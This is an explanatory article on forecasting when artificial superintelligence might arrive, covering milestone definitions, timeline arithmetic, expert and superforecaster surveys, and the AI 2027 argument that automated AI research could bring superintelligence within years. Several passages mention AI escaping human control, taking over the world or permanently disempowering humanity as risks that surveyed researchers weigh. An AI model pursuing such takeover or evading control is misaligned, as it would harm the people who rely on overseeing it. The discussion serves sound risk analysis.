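# When artificial superintelligence might arrive, and why a good outcome is not assumed

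## What superintelligence means and how its date is forecast

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. No publicly known system meets that description, though at least one leading company has made it a goal. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might overtake human abilities, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Forecasts of its arrival range from about a year to many decades away, and people who agree on the date still disagree about whether the result would be good. A fair part of the disagreement about dates arises because forecasters have different events in mind.

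### The milestones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, among them creative scientific work, wisdom and dealing with other people. The definition leaves open what such an intellect would run on and whether it would be conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they accomplish things that no individual could. Bostrom did not count them as intellects, and in many fields they do worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's later wording, which Wikipedia quotes, is nearly the same. It describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters.

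"Much smarter" is hard to test, so some forecasters have put a number on it. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes several people who wrote *AI 2027*. It defines a system as superintelligent if, on nearly every cognitive task, the gap between the system and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The group measures both gaps in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread in a population. If the best human at some task is 4 standard deviations above the median professional, a superintelligence must be 8 above that human and 12 above the median, which on a normal bell curve is far beyond anyone who has ever lived.

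Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence and a much vaguer one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI or closely related terms. OpenAI's definition requires human-level performance or better at "most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many make "most". The definitions share the idea of AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. Popular usage is looser still. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of "AGI" has loosened since it was a term for technical papers, and according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, the meaning of "superintelligence" is now loosening too.

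The large surveys of AI researchers use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, also uses the abbreviation HLMI, but for a less demanding standard. One group of respondents gave dates for "human-level" machine intelligence, which requires machines to beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

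The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the word AGI and forecasts narrower events. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) at roughly the point where an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Forecasters care about this event because such a system could do the research that improves AI, and the rapid growth in ability that might follow is called an intelligence explosion. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's test is whether the system, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

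| Milestone | Whom the AI must match or beat | Range of work |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Skilled humans | Most cognitive work (definitions vary) |
| HLMI | Human workers, on quality and on cost | Every task, physical ones included |
| SAR | A team of the best human researchers without AI | AI research |
| TED-AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI | The best humans, by a wide margin | Virtually all cognitive tasks |

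The milestones in these rows need not arrive in order. HLMI requires machines to do physical work such as wiring a house, and to do it cheaply, so a superintelligence that ran entirely in data centres could arrive before HLMI. The milestones also lack sharp boundaries. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, places AGI and superintelligence on one continuum. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers cannot say exactly when they entered the cloud, even though they start below it and end up above it.

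Small changes in the wording of a survey question can shift the forecast date by decades. Respondents to Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave the same chance by 2116 of "full automation of labor", in which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are 69 years apart.

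Most people also don't notice a capability until it is in use outside the laboratory. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, though software spreads much faster than dynamos did. Some people are counting down to other events. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, includes the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the course of events.

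### Reading a timeline

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when a named milestone will arrive. It should give a probability for each date, because a single year leaves out most of that information. Ord illustrates this with a forecast for TED-AI that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, held in early 2026. The most likely single year (the mode) was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median, the date by which a forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, was 2030. The middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, with 10% on either side. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, but the shape of the forecast is typical. The probability peaks in the near future and has a long tail of later dates, because the event cannot happen before today and has no latest possible date.

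Kokotajlo's median was 2030, but giving only that year would have misrepresented his view by leaving out his uncertainty. Ord says that most listeners take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. *AI 2027* had this problem, and Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists discarding the error bars among the common mistakes. Newspaper phrasing makes this mistake easy. In the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, experts say that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". That phrase describes the early end of a distribution, and someone could accept it while holding a median decades away.

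"Median" is also used for groups, where it usually means the middle answer. A group whose median is 2040 may contain nobody who expects 2040, for example if half say 2030 and half say 2050.

Many forecasts also carry a condition that people leave out when they repeat them. Lifland and colleagues give their dates "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Grace and colleagues asked respondents to the HLMI question to assume that science continues without major disruption. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 50% chance by 2035 if nobody slows down, and also sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule out arrival by then. The unconditional probability is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. A slowdown could delay arrival by years. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from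 2030 to 2040.

### Adding two waits together

The wait for superintelligence has two parts: the time until roughly human-level AI, and the time from there to superintelligence, known as takeoff. Bostrom treated them separately in a piece for the website Edge. He thought human-level AI might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, but expected the next step to be much quicker. Adding estimates for the two parts in the obvious way gives the wrong total.

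Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2040 or 2060. Whichever year it arrives, superintelligence is equally likely to follow 1, 5 or 30 years later. This gives nine equally likely dates for superintelligence.

| Human-level AI arrives in | ASI 1 year later | ASI 5 years later | ASI 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2031 | 2035 | 2060 |
| 2040 | 2041 | 2045 | 2070 |
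| 2060 | 2061 | 2065 | 2090 |

The median of the nine dates for superintelligence is 2060. Adding the median takeoff of 5 years to the median date for human-level AI, 2040, gives 2045, but only four of the nine dates fall by then.

Medians do not add because a median ignores how far away the slow cases are. In this example, if human-level AI comes in 2060 or takeoff lasts 30 years, superintelligence arrives in 2060 or later, however short the other stage is. The chance of avoiding both delays is 2/3 × 2/3, or four in nine. A fast case saves at most ten years on the wait for human-level AI or four on takeoff, too little to offset a delay of 20 or 25 years in the other stage. Averages do add. The average date for human-level AI is about 2043, the average takeoff is 12 years, and the nine possible dates for superintelligence average about 2055.

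The forecast also depends on the assumption that the two waits are unrelated. In the AI Futures Project's model, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff. If that link were perfect in the made-up case, the only possible dates would be 2031, 2045 and 2090, and the median would be 2045 after all. Kokotajlo has doubted that the link runs in this direction, because a later start would leave far more computing power available for a sudden takeoff. If the waits were paired in the opposite order, the dates would be 2045, 2060 and 2061, with a median of 2060.

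All nine dates fall in or after 2031, and eight of them fall by 2076. Counted from 2026, "five to fifty years" gives the same range, 2031 to 2076. Real forecasts now extend beyond both ends of it. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and Lifland and colleagues think that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028. The researcher survey's date for full automation of labour is 2116. Ord's own 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038, for AI powerful enough to double the rate of scientific progress and to take over the world if its aims were wrong.

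### Where the dates come from

Surveys are the simplest method. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged the curves. Surveys like this draw on many people with technical knowledge, but building AI and forecasting it are different skills, and the answers depend on how the question is asked. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

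Trend extrapolation assumes that a measured trend will continue. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of software tasks that AI agents complete half of the time, measured by how long a human professional needs. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The AI Futures Project extrapolated revenue instead. It put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion in late 2025, growing roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion by the end of 2031, which is most of the world economy. The group concedes that this extrapolation is somewhat silly, since every earlier technology boom levelled off. Extrapolation also forecasts only the quantity being measured. Bostrom extended the growth in processor speed and found that hardware would reach the estimated capacity of the human brain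 between 2004 and 2024, but he needed a separate argument for the software.

Models of AI research are meant to capture the causes of the trend. In these models, computing power and researchers' labour produce better AI, which then counts as additional labour. Forecasters run such a model many times with different guesses for the uncertain quantities, and the results form a distribution over dates. This is the only one of the methods that explicitly represents AI speeding up its own development. It also has the most adjustable settings, and the AI Futures Project admits that only some of its model's settings are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

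The last method is judgment, which also plays a part in all the others. In late 2025 Eli Lifland moved a model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. Forecasting platforms pool the judgment of many people. On Metaculus, the average forecaster in February 2026 gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The platform's definition of AGI is awkward because it requires robotic skills but not the ability to carry out long projects or find new scientific ideas. *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that no expert forecast seems especially reliable, and that together they neither establish nor rule out an early arrival. In practice, forecasters combine methods. The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues uses several extrapolations, a model of AI research and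 the forecasters' own adjustments.

### When, and how well

None of these methods directly predicts whether superintelligence would be good for people, because they forecast only what AI will be able to do and when. The outcome also depends on alignment, which means making a system's aims match what its developers or users intend, and on who controls the system and what they want from it. Two people can both expect superintelligence in 2035 even if one expects it to cure most diseases and the other expects humans to lose control.

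Arguments about the outcome often refer to the "default outcome", which is what happens if development continues as it is, with no special effort to change the result. It is therefore conditional, like most of the dates. Someone can think the default outcome would be terrible and still expect things to go well, because they expect companies or governments to change course. Denying that a good outcome is assured is also a weaker claim than predicting a disaster, since it leaves the result uncertain and dependent on what people do. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, judge that companies are not on track to align a SAR, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would make sense only if they thought the default could still be avoided.

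## What surveys say about the date and the outcome

Almost no survey of expert opinion asks when superintelligence will arrive. Most ask when some version of human-level AI will arrive and how good or bad its effects will be. A couple also ask how soon something far better than humans would follow. Since 2023, different groups have given median dates from 2030 to 2116 for AI that can do more or less all the work people do. Median probabilities for human extinction or something comparably bad run from 5% to 25%, and one group of forecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at well under 1%. Much of this variation comes from who was asked and how the questions were worded.

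### An early poll that included superintelligence

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), reports a poll from 2012 and 2013. They wrote to about 550 people and got 170 replies. Those invited had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI or one of two Oxford conferences on AGI, belonged to the Greek association for AI, or were among the 100 most cited living authors in the field. The poll defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower bar than in the later surveys that use the same term.

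Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean answer for the 50% point was later, at 2081, because a few people chose very distant years and the form accepted anything up to 5000.

Müller and Bostrom then asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI being achieved. The median answers were 10% and 75% overall, 5% and 50% among the most cited authors, and 15% and 90% among people from the AGI conferences. Treated as one person's beliefs, the overall medians of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within the following 30 years imply at least a 37.5% chance of superintelligence by 2070. No respondent gave that figure, but it is about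 the closest the poll comes to a date for superintelligence.

Respondents assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence on humanity. On average they gave 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good", 17% to neutral, 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad", which the survey form described as existential catastrophe. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome was 24% among people from the AGI conferences, 8% among the most cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers.

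The AGI conference-goers gave the earliest median date for HLMI and the highest estimate of catastrophe. They also had the highest response rate, at 65%, compared with 29% for the most cited authors and 10% for the Greek association. As a result, they supplied 72 of the 170 responses. One of their two conferences, organised by Bostrom and Müller in Oxford, was about the impacts and risks of AGI. The pooled numbers therefore lean towards the views of people who already took the subject seriously.

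Müller and Bostrom also recovered the unpublished results of a vote at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, where the answers were very different. Of 123 participants, 41% said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

### Thousands of published researchers

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues ran their largest survey, writing to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. They got 2,778 replies, about 15% of the people they contacted. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in their stricter sense that covers every task, by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

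The 50% date barely moved between the first two surveys, from 2061 in 2016 to 2060 in 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The survey cannot show whether researchers learned a great deal in that year or whether their forecasts depend heavily on the latest news.

Grace and colleagues also asked what would come after HLMI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Müller and Bostrom got similar figures a decade earlier, though in the newer survey HLMI already meant a machine that beats human workers at everything. The median respondent also gave about even odds that one argument is broadly correct, namely that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in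 under five years.

### Why the same people gave 2047 and 2116

The survey's other date, 2116, was for the automation of every occupation. In all three surveys, the answers to the tasks question and the occupations question were more than sixty years apart, so the gap is not a fluke of one sample. Grace and colleagues suggest that two differences in how they asked the questions might explain it.

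Only the tasks question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so someone who worries about war or economic collapse could reasonably give a later date for the occupations question. Just before the occupations question, people also estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to go and dated that too. After looking for the hardest job to automate, people would naturally give a distant date for "all occupations", whereas the words "every task" on their own may not bring any particular hard case to mind.

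Another result slightly favours the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then assumed the same pace would continue. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years implied by the tasks question than to the 93 years implied by the occupations question. However, each researcher judged only one area of AI, and the last problems in a field may take the longest to solve.

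In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) notes that analysts must make several judgements when they fit a curve to each person's answers and when they combine the curves, which adds some uncertainty to the result. Asking for years rather than probabilities also has a large effect on the answers. The date "2047" is therefore probably best read as around the middle of the century, if the question is about tasks.

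The 2023 answers are also getting old. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon". Papers such as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) still cite the 2023 figures.

### The 5% figure and its critics

The best-known number from these surveys is about the outcome. Grace and colleagues asked everyone to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, much as Müller and Bostrom had done. The worst option was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave it 5%, the average was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

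About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who leaned pessimistic, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Respondents typically spread their probabilities widely across the options, with a modest lean towards the good end.

Each person also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first asked for the chance that AI advances would cause this. The median answer was 5%, and 47% of respondents gave high estimates. The second asked for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The median was 10%, and 51% gave high estimates. The third limited the event to the next 100 years. The median was 5%, and 41% gave high estimates.

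The 10% is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, and extinction from one cause can't be more probable than extinction from any cause. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But describing a specific cause seems to have made extinction feel more likely, which is a reason not to rely on the difference between 5% and 10%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing of the survey's questions and pointed to AI Impacts' links to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as an existential threat. If researchers who worry about extinction are more likely to answer such a survey, its median estimate of the risk will be too high.

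Grace replies in the FAQ that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few could have quit over the extinction questions. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought about that subject only "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%.

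That last result answers the charge that activists produced the number well. It also makes the number weaker evidence about the world, because people who could barely remember considering the question gave the same answer as everyone else. It can't rule out every bias, since about 85% of the people contacted never replied. Grace accepts that some bias of this kind is hard to eliminate but thinks it is small. One known imbalance would tend to make the survey's dates later and its risk estimates lower, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI sooner and rated the risk higher.

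Another objection is that people who rarely work with probabilities write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". Researchers on a different project gave one group examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than estimates given as percentages. Grace answers that someone who believes the risk is minuscule would naturally round it to 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a slip. Grace adds that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. These are fair replies, but they leave open which format comes closer to what people believe, as Grace acknowledges.

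Grace concedes that the questions group extinction with permanent disempowerment and other disasters on that scale, and that some respondents wrote that they had something other than extinction in mind. Newspaper reports of the finding usually leave this out. More accurately, the median researcher in 2023 gave about a 5% chance to extinction or something about as bad.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's account for Responsible AI UK, concludes that "our survey suggests not". Grace objects that only 4% of the people invited to that survey replied. Either way, the result is compatible with what Grace and colleagues found, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still name misinformation as the biggest worry,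 since misinformation is already here. When Grace and colleagues had researchers rate eleven worrying scenarios, the spread of false information came top, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern.

### Asking people who forecast for a living

Some projects have recruited superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 88 superforecasters and 74 subject experts estimated the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk in general.

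Part of the gap between 0.38% and the researchers' 5% comes from a difference in the questions. The tournament asked only about extinction before 2100, so its figure excludes futures in which humans survive but have no power. But the superforecasters and the AI experts answered the same question, and their estimates differed by a factor of eight. The AI experts knew more about the technology and may have been more inclined to worry about it. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, and the superforecasters' good records come from questions that resolve within a few years.

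The more recent Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In the survey, AGI means AI that outperforms 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

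The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI in this sense existed before 2100. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reports that 205 experts gave these dates. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The institute's own heading describes a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", which omits the condition that it arrives this century. The experts gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2050 if AGI arrives this century, and an 80% chance that it does. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance of arrival by 2050. By the same rough arithmetic, the chance reaches 50% in the later 2050s.

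These dates are surprisingly late compared with those of the 2023 survey. LEAP's AGI is easier to achieve than HLMI, since it excludes physical work and allows a much higher cost, and LEAP's panelists answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. However, the two panels contain different people, and LEAP's panelists may also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's earlier finding that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks.

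The rule about agreement probably matters too. Forecasters like to tie each question to something checkable, and since no instrument detects AGI, LEAP uses a future vote of its own members. This adds a delay if panelists are slow to recognise what has happened. A panelist who believes that AGI will arrive in 2035, but that colleagues will argue about the definition until 2045, would be right to answer 2045.

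The same habit led to a clear misreading in an earlier wave. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer, and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the panelists had estimated what *share* of the panel would later say that each scenario best matched events. A forecaster who was sure that the panel would split in 2030, with 23% choosing rapid progress, 49% moderate and 28% slow, would answer 23% for rapid progress while being certain that most of the panel would reject that description. After a reader objected, the institute reworded its report to describe the figures as expected shares of the panel.

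When LEAP asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the general public. We can't infer their views on superintelligence from these answers, because many of them expect it to arrive after those 20 years, if at all. A separate question about the scale of AI's impact is slightly more relevant. For 2040, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, 24% that it would rank with agriculture, and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans, which is presumably the category superintelligence would belong in.

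### Groups with stronger views

People who work on the dangers of AI give earlier dates and much higher risks. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and the study of other threats to humanity's survival, the organisers surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers, which they gave in February 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033 and a 25% chance by 2030. Half of the group put the 50% date between 2031 and 2036, a narrow range for such a question. Several added that they would have given earlier dates if the definition had left out manual work.

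The same people gave a median probability of 25% to "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They agreed far less on this question, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The 2023 question about the next 100 years was worded similarly, and the median AI researcher answered 5%.

Most of that fivefold difference probably comes from who chooses to work on AI safety. Few people make a career of preventing a catastrophe they consider very unlikely, and those who expect AGI in the 2080s have less reason to work on its safety now. The safety leaders may also have studied the question for longer, but researchers in the 2023 survey who had thought a lot about the subject gave only somewhat higher numbers than the rest. The safety leaders' comments also show that their 25% includes outcomes other than extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but still saw a significant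 chance of permanent disempowerment, which that person thought might not even make the future bad.

A survey of people who volunteered to forecast AI progress in 2025 has a similar slant. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their median date for HLMI, meaning here AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, was 2030. That definition is closer to superintelligence than most, though it does not require the AI to be better by a wide margin. Three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals with views fairly common in the AI safety community.

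National security practitioners are also concerned. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a survey of 111 of them, including former US under secretaries and retired senior officers. According to its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. In the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years, "with artificial superintelligence following closely behind". The respondents' expertise is in security, not AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, supported the work.

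AI researchers may have grown more worried since 2023. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace while 39% chose a faster one. The two results are roughly comparable at best, because wanting a slowdown is not quite the same as feeling more hopeful about a slower pace. Neither result gives a probability of disaster.

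### The results side by side

The dates below are medians, or the 50% point of a combined forecast, and each belongs to the milestone named beside it.

| Survey | Respondents | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 conference-goers and AI researchers | 2040, most professions | 18% on average for existential catastrophe |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters and 74 experts | Not covered here | Extinction from AI by 2100: 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) |
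| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | 2047, every task; 2116, every occupation | 5% for an extremely bad outcome |
| Forecasters of AI progress in 2025 | Volunteers, many of them junior AI professionals | 2030, every cognitive task | Three-quarters gave over 10% to extremely bad outcomes |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | 2033, over 90% of jobs | 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 |
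| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 205 experts | 2050, non-physical work, if AGI comes before 2100 | 57.5% expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | 2047, on the same terms | 69.8% expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years |
| Institute for Security and Technology, published September 2026 | 111 national security practitioners | AGI-like systems within a few years, superintelligence soon after | Most put the risk of catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate |

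## The case for superintelligence within about five years

Some forecasters expect superintelligence sooner than almost anyone in these surveys does. They think AI only has to become very good at AI research to get there, because it can then do the research needed to master other human skills.

The argument is that AI first takes over the coding in AI research, and later the research judgment, such as choosing which experiments to run. A company can then run huge numbers of AI researchers around the clock and fit years of ordinary progress into months. The resulting systems are good enough to master the remaining fields. Proponents think the automation of coding is well advanced and that research judgment is following.

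*AI 2027* presents this argument as a story. Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. During 2027 the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company slows down and a much darker one in which it keeps racing. The AI Futures Model, which the same group released in December 2025, gives numerical estimates for these steps.

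### Automating the coding

The model's first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate when one will arrive, the group began with METR's time horizons, which rate software tasks by how long they take a human professional.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours has about even odds of completing a task that takes a human expert five hours, though the agent usually works several times faster.

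Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of roughly five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later and reached about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in earlier years.

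To get a date from this trend, a forecaster must decide what horizon an automated coder would need. Suppose the 80% horizon were one work week, or 40 hours, and an automated coder needed one work year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to grow 50-fold, which is about 5.6 doublings. That would take 20 months at the recent pace and more than three years at the old one. Nobody knows the right threshold, though. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his threshold from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the recent pace, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

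The model also allows the trend to speed up or slow down. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, while help from AI speeds up research. The doublings may also get easier, because an AI that beat humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the horizon should eventually grow faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that assuming steady exponential growth instead moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder five years later, to 2034.

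Time horizons have known weaknesses. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, and the humans it times come to each task without background, like a new hire. Most real work is messier. METR also has few measurements of long tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks.

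The same proportional increase in time horizon can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth may therefore have been easier than it looked on the chart.

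Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons on METR's chart with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, estimates based on the chart are 33 times as long as the horizon Naam finds at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. If a 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would lag the chart by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace. That delay would still be compatible with early dates, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

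The forecasters came to distrust the time-horizon threshold too. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. One uses AI company revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028.

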